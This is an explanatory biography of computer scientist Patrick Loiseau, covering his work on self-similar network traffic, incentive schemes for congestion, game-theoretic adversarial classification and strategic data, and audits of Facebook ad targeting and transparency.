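# Patrick Loiseau's career, from network modelling to algorithmic fairness

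## Physics, Internet traffic and a first turn to incentives, 2002–2011

Patrick Loiseau is a French computer scientist who works on game theory, statistical learning and the fairness of algorithms. He is a research director at Inria, France's national institute for computer science. Since March 2022, he and Vianney Perchet have led its FairPlay team, which Inria runs jointly with the advertising company Criteo and the school ENSAE. He started in physics, then worked on the statistics of Internet traffic before turning to his current subjects.

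### Training in Lyon

In 2002 Loiseau entered the physics department of the École normale supérieure (ENS) de Lyon, a selective state school that trains researchers and teachers. He passed the agrégation, the national competitive examination for teachers, in 2005 and received a master's degree in non-linear and statistical physics in 2006. His master's thesis was on wavelets, mathematical functions used to split a signal into its fluctuations at different time scales. Paulo Gonçalves of Inria co-supervised it, then advised his doctorate in computer science with the networking researcher Pascale Vicat-Blanc Primet. Loiseau defended his doctoral thesis in December 2009. In July 2010 he also received a master's degree in mathematics from Université Pierre et Marie Curie and École Polytechnique. He had already learned much of the mathematics from Julien Barral, whom he thanks in his doctoral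 thesis for teaching him what a physics course had left out.

### Why traffic never smooths out

Engineers who planned telephone networks relied on the Poisson model, in which calls begin independently of one another at a steady average rate. In this model, random ups and downs in traffic largely cancel over longer intervals. But in the early 1990s, two groups of researchers found that bursts and lulls in computer network traffic persist whether one counts packets (the small blocks into which computers cut data for sending) by the second or by the minute. This property is called self-similarity.

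The Hurst parameter, H, measures long memory in traffic. Over a period k times longer, the running total of traffic typically fluctuates around its average trend by k^H times as much. With H = 0.5, the value for traffic without long memory, fluctuations over a period 100 times longer are 10 times larger. The average volume is 100 times larger, so the fluctuations shrink by a factor of 10 relative to it. With H = 0.75, they shrink by a factor of only about three.

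In 1997 the mathematician Murad Taqqu and his collaborators proposed an explanation based on the sizes of the files people send. These sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that very large values are rare but not negligible. The probability that a file is larger than w falls roughly as w^(−α) for large w, where α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.5, files above a gigabyte are only about 32 times rarer than files above 100 megabytes. For any α between 1 and 2, the average size is finite but the variance is infinite.

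Taqqu's model has many independent senders, each of which alternates between transmitting and silence. A huge file keeps its sender busy for a very long time, and so traffic now remains correlated with traffic much later. As the number of senders and then the period of observation go to infinity, the total traffic becomes self-similar with

H = (3 − α)/2.

A tail index of α = 1.5 gives H = (3 − 1.5)/2 = 0.75, and an index of 1.1 gives 0.95. At α = 2, H falls to 0.5 and the long memory disappears. H remains 0.5 for any larger α. Heavy-tailed silences have the same effect as heavy-tailed transfers, and the heavier of the two tails determines H.

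### A test on a real network

There was little evidence for the formula. A recording of real Internet traffic contains only one distribution of file sizes, so it tests the formula at a single value of α, and daily and weekly cycles distort the measurement. Simulations can vary α, as Park, Kim and Crovella (1996) had done in *On the relationship between file sizes, transport protocols, and self-similar network traffic*, which simulated transfers of files with heavy-tailed sizes. Their results departed from the prediction, probably because the runs were short and the estimators biased.

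In *Investigating self-similarity and heavy-tailed distributions on a large scale experimental facility* (2010), Loiseau, Gonçalves and colleagues instead set α themselves on a physical network. They used Grid5000, a French research facility with about 5,000 processors and its own optical links between cities. One hundred machines in Lyon sent data to one hundred in Rennes over a shared link of 1 gigabit per second. The team drew the transfer lengths from a heavy-tailed distribution with a mean of 0.24 seconds, or about 100 packets, and repeated the experiment for ten values of α from 1.1 to 4. Each run lasted eight hours and produced about five million transfers. The team capped each sender at 5 megabits per second, which kept total traffic to at most half the link's capacity, so congestion could not alter the prescribed lengths.

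They then estimated α and H separately. For α, they reassembled the captured packets into transfers and examined their sizes. For H, they counted packets in 100-microsecond windows and used wavelets to compute the energy of the fluctuations at each time scale. For a self-similar signal, plotting this energy against the time scale on logarithmic axes gives a straight line, whose slope yields H.

The straight line that matters for Taqqu's formula began only above the average duration of a transfer. When the team made transfers ten times longer, the line's starting point moved from 0.64 to 10.28 seconds. At scales of a few milliseconds, the pattern of traffic depended on the protocol, the set of rules by which machines send packets. TCP, which carries most Internet traffic, sent packets in small bursts, while the simpler UDP spaced them out. Above about 20 seconds this difference had vanished,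 and with both protocols the estimates of H followed the formula closely over the whole range of α. This went some way towards settling a dispute over whether TCP itself causes self-similarity, by showing that it does not when there is no congestion.

The formula fits least well where the tail is heaviest. *Investigating self-similarity and heavy tailed distributions on a large scale experimental facility* (Loiseau, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2008), an earlier report on the same project, gives figures for two runs in which the heavier of the two tails had an index of 1.1. The formula predicts H = 0.95 for these runs, but the team measured about 0.87, with margins of about 0.06, so the prediction is just outside the margins. Earlier studies had found larger gaps of the same kind, and the team knew of no definitive explanation.

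In his doctoral thesis, *Contributions to the Analysis of Scaling Laws and Quality of Service*, Loiseau (2009) extended the experiments to networks with congestion and packet loss. Taqqu's model requires senders to act independently, but on a crowded link they do not, because TCP slows a sender down when packets go missing. The formula still held under moderate random losses. Heavy losses changed the sending pattern so much that he had to reconsider what counts as a single transfer. When traffic filled the link completely, the relation still held for the traffic of a subset of the senders. He also found that heavy tails do not always mean poor service. In simulations with UDP, a low α increased packet loss once the router's buffer, which holds waiting packets, was large enough, but in experiments with TCP it did not necessarily do so.

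Measuring α on a busy commercial link poses a further problem, because recording every packet takes a lot of resources. An operator can keep a random sample instead, but sampling distorts the transfer sizes. If the operator keeps one packet in a hundred, a transfer of ten packets is missed entirely nine times out of ten, and the operator cannot tell how many such transfers were missed. A transfer that appears as one packet may have contained five packets or two hundred, and multiplying everything by a hundred does not correct this. Transfers of ten thousand packets are measured well, since about a hundred packets of each are kept, but α describes precisely these large transfers, and there are few of them.

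At the SIGMETRICS conference in June 2009, Loiseau, Gonçalves and three co-authors presented a maximum likelihood method for estimating α, which chooses the value that makes the sampled counts most probable. The method outperformed existing estimators, and Loiseau showed that those estimators were approximations to it.

### From packets to heartbeats

The last part of the thesis used large-deviations theory, which concerns the probability that an average over a long period strays far from its expected value. Loiseau proved that, for a class of random processes, one can obtain these probabilities from a single long recording instead of many repetitions. He applied the result to TCP connections, where it gives probabilistic bounds on a user's throughput.

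From January to November 2010 Loiseau was a postdoctoral fellow at Inria near Paris, where he worked with Barral and Michel Sorine on heart-rate variability. The intervals between heartbeats, like packet counts, fluctuate on many time scales at once, and a patient's recording is again a single realisation of a random process. Loiseau had already analysed heartbeat data during a student internship in 2004.

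### Games and the peak hour

In December 2010 he moved to the University of California, Santa Cruz, as a postdoc with John Musacchio. Until October 2011 he held that position and was also a visiting member of Jean Walrand's Network Economics Group at Berkeley. His topic was now game theory. He and Musacchio worked on models in which the people behind the traffic choose what to do, whereas in the earlier traffic models a sender was a random source with a given distribution of file sizes. The two would also study a game between an attacker and a defender.

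In game theory, a game is a model of several decision-makers in which each one's payoff depends on what all of them do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It may not be good for any of the players. If everyone watches films at seven in the evening and the network slows down, one person who waits until midnight bears all the inconvenience without noticeably reducing the congestion, so nobody waits. Economists call relief from congestion a public good because all users benefit from it, whether or not they helped to bring it about.

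An Internet provider could reward people for moving their use to quieter hours. Loiseau, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Incentive Schemes for Internet Congestion Management*, compared two ways of doing so at a conference in 2011, and the full analysis followed in a journal three years later. Time-of-day pricing pays a fixed amount r for each unit of data that a user moves out of the peak. The raffle fixes the total reward R instead. If a user moves an amount x and all users together move G, that user receives

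R · x/G.

The provider can pay this out as a share, or hold a lottery in which the user wins the whole prize R with probability x/G. The idea of financing a public good by lottery came from the economist John Morgan. Either way, the provider recovers the cost by raising everyone's subscription price.

Suppose the prize is $100 and users move ten gigabits in all. Someone who moved two of them has a 20% chance of winning, worth $20 on average, or $10 per gigabit. If other users move more and the total rises to twenty gigabits, the same two gigabits give a 10% chance, worth $10, or $5 per gigabit. The provider still pays $100, whereas paying a fixed $10 per gigabit would cost it $200.

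Loiseau, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) proved in *Incentive Mechanisms for Internet Congestion Management* that each scheme has exactly one Nash equilibrium. As G, the total amount of data moved, rises, the network runs faster at peak time and users have less reason to move their own data. The amount they want to move therefore falls as G rises, so it can equal G at only one point. They also proved that a provider with full knowledge of its users can choose R or r so that this equilibrium is the best outcome for the users as a whole. The right reward per gigabit equals the total benefit to the remaining peak traffic when moving one more gigabit reduces congestion.

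In their numerical example, 1,000 users share a link of 1 gigabit per second with a two-hour peak. The optimal reward adds $5.50 to each user's subscription. It lowers peak load only from 99% to 92% of capacity, but average delay falls by 90% because delay rises very steeply as a link approaches saturation.

With full knowledge, then, the two schemes do equally well, and the case for the raffle rests on what happens when the provider is wrong. The team supposed that moving data out of the peak costs users 50% more, in inconvenience, than the provider had estimated when it set the rewards:

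| Scheme | Gigabits moved | Total welfare of users |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 37 | about 0 |
| Time-of-day pricing | 127 | 61,000 |
| Raffle | 395 | 75,200 |
| Best possible | 467 | 75,400 |

Welfare under the raffle is 0.3% below the best possible, against about 20% under time-of-day pricing. The raffle does better because its reward per gigabit, R/G, adjusts automatically. When fewer people than expected give up their evening use, G is small and each gigabit earns a larger share of the prize, which leads some users to give up their evening use after all. The ideal reward also rises in this case, because reducing traffic is worth more on a more crowded network. A fixed price r stays at the level chosen from the mistaken estimate.

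The raffle's advantage depends on how the harm from congestion grows with traffic. If the harm per unit of traffic grows almost in proportion to the traffic, the ideal reward hardly changes with G, the raffle overcorrects, and the fixed price does better. Loiseau and colleagues had to construct an artificial example to show this. In most standard models of queues, delay climbs ever more steeply as traffic grows, which favours the raffle, although the theorem requires the curvature to be strong enough and covers only small errors. The result for a 50% error comes from the numerical example, in which the team assumed users' preferences rather than measuring them. The model also assumes that the provider misjudges only the cost of moving data, and that users value a lottery ticket at its average winnings.

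The raffle nonetheless tolerated larger errors in setting the incentive. In the same example, it left users better off than no reward for any prize up to about 14 times the optimal one, whereas a time-of-day price did harm once it passed twice its optimum. The team also saw a possible use in electricity grids, where a supplier could run the scheme without exchanging messages with households in real time.

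## EURECOM and learning from people who act strategically, 2011–2017

In November 2011 Loiseau became an assistant professor at EURECOM, a graduate engineering school and research centre in Sophia-Antipolis, in the south of France. He taught game theory, network economics and statistical data analysis there until August 2017. He started in the Networking and Security department and moved to Data Science at the beginning of 2016. By then, machine learning had become central to his research.

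In 2012 Loiseau and Jean Walrand, his former host at Berkeley, chaired a new workshop on pricing and incentives in networks. For the next two years it ran jointly with NetEcon, an established workshop on the economics of networks and computer systems. He co-chaired the programme every year until 2015 and headed NetEcon's steering committee from 2013 to 2021.

In most of his research from this period, Loiseau studied how to learn from strategic data, which are supplied or altered by people who care what an algorithm will do with the data. Standard learning methods assume that their examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which does not react to the algorithm. That is reasonable for telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, but spammers reword their messages to get past a filter, and patients who fear higher insurance premiums may blur their answers to a medical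 survey. Loiseau treated these people and the user of the algorithm as players in a game, and used the Nash equilibrium to find which algorithm works best once everyone has adapted.

### Catching an attacker who adapts

Loiseau worked with John Musacchio and Lemonia Dritsoula of Santa Cruz to apply this approach to adversarial classification, the task of telling attacks from normal behaviour when the attacker adapts to the classifier. Their first papers, in 2012, described an attack by a single number and required the defender to classify by setting a threshold on that number. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) dropped both restrictions.

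In their model, a user is an attacker with probability p. The defender sees only the user's behaviour v, a list of features such as the number of visits to each server. Normal users behave at random according to a known distribution P, while the attacker chooses v. The defender chooses a classifier, a rule that says which behaviours to flag as attacks. The attacker receives

R(v) − d if the defender flags v, and R(v) if not,

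where R(v) is the reward from the attack and d is the penalty for detection. The defender receives

−(attacker's payoff) − ((1 − p)/p) · a · q,

where a is the cost of a false alarm and q is the share of normal users whom the defender flags.

Both the attacker and the defender must randomise, because either would lose by being predictable. If the defender always flagged the same behaviours, for example, the attacker would pick the most rewarding of the others. In principle, the defender could randomise over every possible classifier. Six possible behaviours allow 64 classifiers, and each further behaviour doubles the number. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender loses nothing by using only threshold rules, which flag a behaviour v if its reward R(v) is at least a given value. For six behaviours there are at most seven such rules, including the one that never flags anyone.

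The proof starts from the fact that both payoffs depend on the defender's strategy only through the probability of detecting each behaviour. In equilibrium, this probability never falls as the attacker's reward rises, because otherwise the attacker could earn more at less risk. A defender can produce any non-decreasing pattern of probabilities by drawing a threshold at random.

The equilibrium probabilities are simple. Let r₁, r₂, … be the possible rewards in increasing order. Within the range where the players randomise, the defender sets the threshold at rᵢ with probability

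(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/d,

and the attacker chooses reward rᵢ with probability

((1 − p)/p) · (a/d) · P(rᵢ).

The probabilities at the ends of the range adjust so that each set sums to 1. The attacker therefore imitates normal users, but only in the more rewarding behaviours.

Suppose that the rewards run from 1 to 6 and the detection penalty is 4. Each extra unit of reward then needs an extra 1/4 chance of detection to offset it, since 1/4 × 4 = 1. Suppose also that a false alarm costs 4 and that 200 of every 1,000 users are attackers. If normal users are distributed as in the table, the equilibrium is as follows:

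| Reward | Normal users | Attackers | Chance of detection | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 240 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 80 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 1/4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 1/2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 3/4 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

The defender randomly picks a threshold of 4, 5 or 6, or flags nobody, each with probability 1/4. An attacker gains 3 on average from any reward between 3 and 6, so has no reason to prefer one. At rewards 4, 5 and 6, half the users are attackers, so the expected gain from flagging a user equals the expected loss from a false alarm, and the defender has no reason to prefer flagging or not flagging. At reward 3, normal users outnumber attackers, so flagging would lose more than it gains on average.

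The defender lets a quarter of the most damaging attacks through, even though so few normal users behave that way, because if it always flagged reward 6, attackers would abandon it and the alarms there would hit only normal users. If the penalty for a false alarm falls from 4 to 1, the defender chooses a threshold of 3, 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability, catches every attack with reward 6, and reduces the attacker's average payoff to 2.

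Common methods such as logistic regression fix the shape of the boundary between attacks and normal behaviour in advance, then fit it to past examples. Dritsoula and colleagues concluded that such a classifier cannot be optimal, however it is fitted, unless the attacker's reward has the same shape. They also computed the value of collecting more data. In their example, a defender who counts visits to a valuable server can also start recording failed connections, which are common when an attacker scans a network for weaknesses. The defender gains a good deal while attackers are unaware of the new measurement, but loses much of that gain once they learn of it and adapt.

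Adversarial classification differs from strategic classification, in which ordinary people change their features to get a better decision. Someone might pay off a credit card before applying for a loan. The applicant is not an intruder, and paying off the card may make them a safer borrower. A lender would need to predict repayment even if applicants never adapted, whereas spam filters exist only because there are spammers. Loiseau later studied the related problem of selecting strategic candidates.

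### Trading privacy against a shared estimate

Some people who alter their data want the analysis to succeed. A patient may hope that a study leads to a treatment but not want to reveal an exact test result. Loiseau and Stratis Ioannidis, then a researcher at the technology company Technicolor, modelled this conflict in *Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game* (2013).

In their game, an analyst wants to learn how a private quantity, such as a test result, depends on public features such as age and weight. Linear regression estimates one coefficient for each feature. Each person i adds random noise to their private value before releasing it and tells the analyst how much noise they added. The precision λᵢ is 1 divided by the total variance of the released value, so more noise means lower precision, and λᵢ = 0 means that the person releases nothing. Each person chooses λᵢ to minimise

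cᵢ(λᵢ) + F(V).

The privacy cost cᵢ rises with precision at an increasing rate. V is the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients, which describes their uncertainty, and F turns it into a single number, such as the sum of the coefficients' variances. F(V) is the same for everyone, so accuracy is a public good, like the relief from congestion in Loiseau's earlier raffle.

The game can have trivial equilibria in which the estimate fails completely. If there are several coefficients to estimate and nobody else releases data, one person's data cannot determine them all, so nobody has a reason to start. Ioannidis and Loiseau proved that there is exactly one other equilibrium. Their proof uses the sum of everyone's privacy costs plus a single F(V). When one person changes their precision, this sum changes by exactly as much as that person's own cost, so an equilibrium is a point where nobody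 can lower the sum alone. Wherever the estimate is possible, the sum is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, so it has only one lowest point. People will reach this point without calculating it in advance if they start with usable data and keep adjusting their precision in response to one another.

As with congestion, the equilibrium is not the best outcome for the group, because people add too much noise. If the privacy cost is proportional to λᵏ and F is the sum of the variances, the group's total cost at equilibrium is at most n^(1/(k+1)) times the lowest possible. For n = 10,000 people and k = 3, this bound is a factor of ten.

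The 2013 paper also contained an error. When the noise is fixed, generalised least squares, which gives more weight to more precise data, is the most accurate linear unbiased estimator. Ioannidis and Loiseau asked whether a less accurate estimator could give a better result by leading people to supply better data. In Theorem 6, they claimed that it could not, at least when F is the sum of the variances. They published a correction with Nicolas Gast and Benjamin Roussillon in July 2019. Roussillon, Gast and colleagues (2021) summarise the corrected result in *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources*. Generalised least squares may not be the best choice, but another linear unbiased estimator can improve on it only by a limited factor, however many people take part.

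### A minimum precision in place of payment

*A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects* (Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau, 2015) shows how much extra participants help when each of them can add noise and the analyst wants only a population average, the case where the answer is clearest. Michela Chessa was a postdoctoral researcher with Loiseau at EURECOM from 2013 to 2015, and Jens Grossklags worked at Pennsylvania State University.

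Suppose that n identical people each have privacy cost cλᵏ. If all choose precision λ, the variance of the estimated average is 1/(nλ). Each person raises their precision until the extra privacy cost equals the reduction in variance that it brings:

ckλ^(k−1) = 1/(nλ)².

Solving for λ gives a precision proportional to n^(−2/(k+1)). The variance 1/(nλ) is therefore proportional to

n^(−1+2/(k+1)).

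The variance would be proportional to n^(−1) if the quality of the data were fixed. For k = 3 the exponent is −1/2, so multiplying the number of people by 100 divides the variance by only 10, rather than 100, because each person relies more on the others and releases data only a tenth as precise. The formula holds once n is large enough that everyone adds some noise.

An analyst could pay for better data, but Chessa and colleagues cite a survey in which only about a quarter of people would accept money for personal information. They proposed a minimum precision instead. Each person may release data at precision η or better, or release nothing. If η is slightly above the equilibrium precision, everyone would like to give a little less, but the only smaller amount on offer is zero. Someone who withdraws saves cη^k in privacy cost and raises the variance from 1/(nη) to 1/((n − 1)η). The highest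 minimum that everyone will accept makes these two amounts equal:

η^(k+1) = 1/(cn(n − 1)).

In a large population, this minimum is k^(1/(k+1)) times the precision that people would choose freely. For k = 3, each person's data become about 32% more precise and the variance falls by 24%, the same reduction the analyst would get by recruiting 73% more people. Chessa and colleagues put the improvement at 25–30% for values of k between about 2 and 10. The minimum does not change the rate at which variance falls as the population grows, so for k = 3, a hundred times as many people still cuts the variance only tenfold.

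They also proved that a suitable minimum precision improves the estimate when people value privacy differently, provided one can rank them consistently from least to most concerned. The most concerned person then limits how high the minimum can go. The analyst must know fairly well how much people value privacy, because if the minimum is too high, there is no equilibrium in which everyone takes part. If people announce whether they will participate before choosing their precision, a low minimum may lead some to stay out because they expect the others to make up for it.

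### Which assumptions later papers relaxed

In all these models, the players know a great deal. In the attack game, both sides know the rewards, the penalties, the proportion of attackers and the behaviour of normal users. The attacker keeps the reward even when the defender detects the attack. Dritsoula and colleagues thought this reasonable for a malicious app that earns money before the app store removes it, but not for spam, since nobody sees a message that the filter has blocked. They also assumed the same detection penalty for every attack, whereas a fine for tax fraud usually depends on the amount.

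Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, relaxed these assumptions. In their model there are several types of attacker, and the defender does not know which type is attacking. A successful attack v earns the attacker U(v), a detected one costs the attacker D(v), and the two can vary freely from one attack to another. When there is only one type, the defender should flag v with probability

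(U(v) − G)/(U(v) + D(v)),

or never if this is negative. G is the average payoff that the defender concedes to the attacker. In the example with rewards from 1 to 6, G is 3 and the formula reduces to (R(v) − 3)/4. With several types, the defender computes this probability for each of them and uses the highest.

The defender then needs only one number per type of attacker, however many behaviours are possible, and can learn these numbers from labelled examples without knowing how common attacks are or how normal users behave. Roussillon and Loiseau illustrated the method with 284,807 card payments made in September 2013. They assumed that a fraudster gains the amount of the payment if the bank misses the fraud and nothing otherwise. The method flagged €700 payments with a probability of about 0.9 when blocking a valid payment cost the bank 0.6% of its amount, and about 0.1 when it cost 7.4%.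 These results show how the method treats realistic amounts, but not how well it would catch real criminals, because the simulation replaced the recorded frauds with attackers who follow the model. The defender must still know what each type of attacker stands to gain or lose.

Dritsoula and colleagues pointed out that the defender's equilibrium strategy also minimises the worst loss that any attacker can inflict. Its guarantee therefore doesn't require a rational attacker and holds against a clumsy one or an automated script, provided the defender has the right values for R(v). Roussillon and Loiseau showed how to include attackers who follow a fixed pattern, but left out attacks by algorithms that learn as they go.

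The 2013 model of the regression game assumed that everyone knows everyone else's features, which is implausible in a large study. Roussillon and colleagues let each person know only their own features and the distribution that other people's features are drawn from. They proved that the variance still falls more slowly than with data of fixed quality, and they extended the result to people whose privacy costs grow at different rates. If costs are linear (k = 1), the variance does not approach zero, because people reduce their precision as fast as newcomers add data. This case can easily arise when people produce their data by averaging repeated measurements, because precision and work are then both proportional to the number of measurements.

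The regression models also assume that people honestly report how much noise they have added. Roussillon and colleagues found the same rates for ordinary least squares, which ignores these reports and weights all data equally. But a single person with a very high cost of providing data can then make the estimate arbitrarily bad. The benefit of recruiting more participants also depends heavily on the exponent k, which remains an assumption about how people value privacy or effort.

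### The habilitation

Loiseau (2016) brought this research together in his habilitation thesis, *Combining game theory and statistical learning for security, privacy and networked systems*. The habilitation is a French post-doctoral qualification for directing research. He defended the thesis at EURECOM in December 2016, and Vianney Perchet, who later led FairPlay with him, sat on the committee.

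Part of Loiseau's research plan continued the work on strategic data. He wanted to study players with incomplete information and develop a general theory of how much one can learn from such data. The plan ended with a newer subject, learning algorithms that affect people's lives in areas such as hiring and justice. The people affected often cannot understand how these algorithms work. Loiseau proposed to make them more transparent by building a tool that would let users examine them together and by defining what counts as an explanation. He also proposed to make them fairer by designing algorithms under constraints that people would find acceptable.

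## The Max Planck Institute and the audits of Facebook advertising, 2014–2023

From July to September 2014, Loiseau visited the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Saarbrücken, Germany, as a guest of Krishna Gummadi, who heads its research on networked systems. He returned as a visiting researcher from April 2016 to October 2018 on a fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation. Alan Mislove, who taught computer science at Northeastern University in Boston, and Oana Goga were also central to the work that followed. Goga had worked with Loiseau on network traffic in Lyon and later joined the French research agency CNRS in Grenoble.

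In 2015 Goga, Loiseau, Gummadi and two co-authors showed that matching a person's accounts across social networks is often unreliable on a large scale. The group then turned to targeted advertising, in which advertisers choose which users may see an ad. It concentrated on Facebook, the largest social network and often the first to introduce new ways of targeting. In their October 2017 talk *Targeted Advertising on Social Media*, Speicher, Grigic-Hlaca and colleagues grouped the work under transparency, control, fairness and privacy.

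Loiseau was not first author of any of the resulting papers. Till Speicher of the Max Planck Institute was first author of the paper on discrimination, on which Loiseau is eighth of nine authors. Athanasios Andreou, a doctoral student of Goga and Loiseau at EURECOM, was first author of two papers, and Mislove's student Giridhari Venkatadri was first author of another.

### Judging an ad by its audience

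In October 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers on Facebook could exclude users from housing ads by "ethnic affinity". Facebook assigned this category based on users' interest in content about ethnic communities. After a lawsuit and much criticism, Facebook banned the use of the category in ads about housing, jobs and financial services. In *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018) argued that such a ban is far from sufficient.

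Facebook offered advertisers three ways to choose an audience. They could select users by attributes such as age or interests, upload a list of names, email addresses or phone numbers for Facebook to match to accounts, or request a look-alike audience of users who resemble the advertiser's existing customers. Banning an attribute has no effect on uploaded lists or look-alike audiences.

The team proposed judging ads only by who ends up in the target audience, however the advertiser selected it. They had considered judging ads by the advertiser's intention, but intentions are hard to observe, and a careless advertiser can exclude people without meaning to. A test based on the targeting process would need separate rules for every method and every attribute.

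Their measure starts from the relevant audience, the users who would find an ad useful and might respond to it. For a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, the representation ratio is

(share of relevant users with the attribute who are targeted) / (share of relevant users without it who are targeted).

A ratio of 1 means that both groups are equally likely to be in the target audience. Disparity is the ratio or its inverse, whichever is larger, so it measures exclusion as well as favouritism. The team suggested treating a disparity above 1.25 (1/0.8) as discriminatory, following the 80% rule in US employment practice, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another group's.

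They measured a ratio of 0.18 for Black users and the attribute "very conservative". If an advertiser using that attribute reached 200 of every 1,000 other users, it would reach only 36 of every 1,000 Black users. The disparity is 1/0.18, or about 5.6, more than four times the threshold.

### What the voter records showed

To measure such ratios, the team needed to know users' race, which Facebook did not provide. North Carolina publishes voter records that include race, sex and age. For each group, the team drew 10,000 voters at random and had Facebook match them to accounts. They then relied on the audience sizes that Facebook estimates for advertisers, without running any ads.

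Ads could reach between 57% and 71% of the people on each list. According to Facebook's data, 91.4% of the reachable users on the list of women were women, and 82.5% of those on the list of Black voters had African American affinity. The figures for Hispanic and Asian voters were lower, at 50.8% and 28.8%, but these groups made up only 2.2% and 1.0% of the voter records. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook's affinity categories describe interests rather than race.

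The team then checked how common each of Facebook's attributes was among voters of each race. Facebook kept more than 1,100 ready-made attributes for US users, and many apparently neutral ones were closely correlated with race:

| Attribute | Group | Representation ratio | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American affinity | Black | 7.06 | 7.1 |
| Very liberal | White | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| Very conservative | Black | 0.18 | 5.6 |
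| Online games | White | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Hiking | White | 2.27 | 2.3 |
| Vegetarianism | Asian | 2.23 | 2.2 |
| Country music | Asian | 0.48 | 2.1 |

Every attribute in the table exceeds the threshold, but Facebook's ban covered only the first. Advertisers could also search hundreds of thousands of more specific interests. For example, women made up 90% of the users interested in the magazine *Marie Claire*, compared with 54% of US users. Facebook's suggestions of related interests sometimes led to more skewed audiences. One series of suggestions went from an interest whose audience was 37% conservative to one whose audience was 95% conservative.

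Look-alike audiences spread a bias to many more users. From each list of 10,000 voters, Facebook produced five groups of about 4.2 million users, ordered by how closely they resembled the people on the list. African American affinity was 5.5 times as common among the listed Black voters as among US users generally, 5.2 times as common in the closest look-alike group, and 5.1 times in the next. Disparity declined as the resemblance weakened, but it fell below 1.25 in only one of the look-alike groups that the team built from single-race lists. An employer whose current customers or staff are mostly of one race could therefore unintentionally produce a skewed audience of millions.

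Speicher and colleagues suggested that platforms could use the same tool to reduce bias by adding look-alike users from under-represented groups to the target audience, but they left testing this idea to later work. The paper was nominated for the best paper award at its conference.

### Relevance and delivery

The measure depends heavily on who counts as relevant. Suppose an ad for men's clothes targets 90 men and 10 women. If the relevant audience contains 500 men and 500 women, the ratio for women is (10/500)/(90/500), or 0.11, and the disparity is 9. If it contains 900 men and 100 women, one in ten of each group is targeted and the disparity is 1. Speicher and colleagues assumed throughout that the relevant audience has the same make-up as the population, which is reasonable for housing, since everyone needs it, but less so for a job that requires a particular qualification. An auditor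 would have to estimate the relevant audience separately, and an advertiser could dispute the estimate.

The paper also measures only targeting. Facebook shows an ad to only some of its target audience. It holds an auction each time it has space for an ad, and the result depends partly on how it predicts the user will respond. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Mislove and others, without Loiseau, ran job ads with identical targeting and found large differences in who saw them. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while about 75% of the people who saw ads for taxi jobs were Black. A measure based only on the advertiser's targeting choices would have missed these differences.

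### What Facebook told its users

From 2014, Facebook users could click "Why am I seeing this?" beside an ad and read an explanation. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (February 2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and their co-authors tested these explanations with a browser extension that recorded ads and the reasons given for them. Thirty-five of the researchers' colleagues and relatives installed the extension, which collected 26,173 ads.

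Outsiders cannot tell how other advertisers chose their audiences, so the team also bought its own ads, recommending holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, and targeted them at the volunteers. Of its 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer. In 79 of these, the team had required users to have two or three attributes, but the explanations always named only one.

In all 23 campaigns that tested attributes of the same kind, such as two interests, Facebook named only the more common one. The team regarded this as strong evidence of a rule rather than proof. If an advertiser selected people interested in both video games and photography, the explanation mentioned video games, an interest of 915 million users, and omitted photography, an interest of 659 million. A dishonest advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding a more common one of the same kind.

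Some explanations were also misleading. The team specified no location in 65 campaigns, but the explanations all suggested that the advertiser might have wanted to reach people living near the user. When a criterion came from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, Facebook named the broker but not the criterion. Brokers supplied 45% of the ready-made attributes for US users, including income and net worth. None of these attributes appeared on the page where Facebook listed what it had inferred about each person.

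The volunteers were not representative of Facebook's users, but one incomplete explanation is enough to show that the explanations can be incomplete. Matt Hural, a product manager at Facebook, told Quartz that people consistently preferred to see only a few reasons. The company also said it was working to fix the location error and that its review process aimed to stop malicious ads before they ran. Hural's answer does not explain why Facebook should show the most common reason, since an equally short explanation could give the rarest or most sensitive one. The study was runner-up for the 2019 privacy award of Inria and the CNIL, France's data protection authority.

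### A leak in the contact lists

Contact lists could also expose personal data. Facebook did not tell advertisers which accounts it had matched to a list, only roughly how many. But it rounded these estimates in a predictable way, and it counted a person once even if a list contained both their email address and their phone number. Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues, in *Privacy Risks with Facebook’s PII-based Targeting*, found that comparing enough estimates could reveal which phone number belonged to the owner of a given email address. ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information.)

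They tested this on 22 volunteers and found the phone numbers of 19, each in under 20 minutes after the preparation. Of the other three, one had never given Facebook a number and two had given several. In a second test, they found the numbers of nine of the ten vulnerable visitors to a website. The attack required no ad and cost nothing, and its victims could not detect it.

Venkatadri and colleagues proposed that Facebook count each contact detail separately, so that the total would no longer show whether two of them belonged to the same person. Steve Weis, who had worked at Facebook and taken part in its response, discussed that response in a 2019 talk, *Addressing Privacy Risks of Targeted Advertising*. He objected that the proposal would count some people twice and overstate the audience. As a stopgap, he said, the company withheld estimates for audiences that combined several kinds of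 contact detail. Venkatadri and colleagues described the change as a variant of their proposal.

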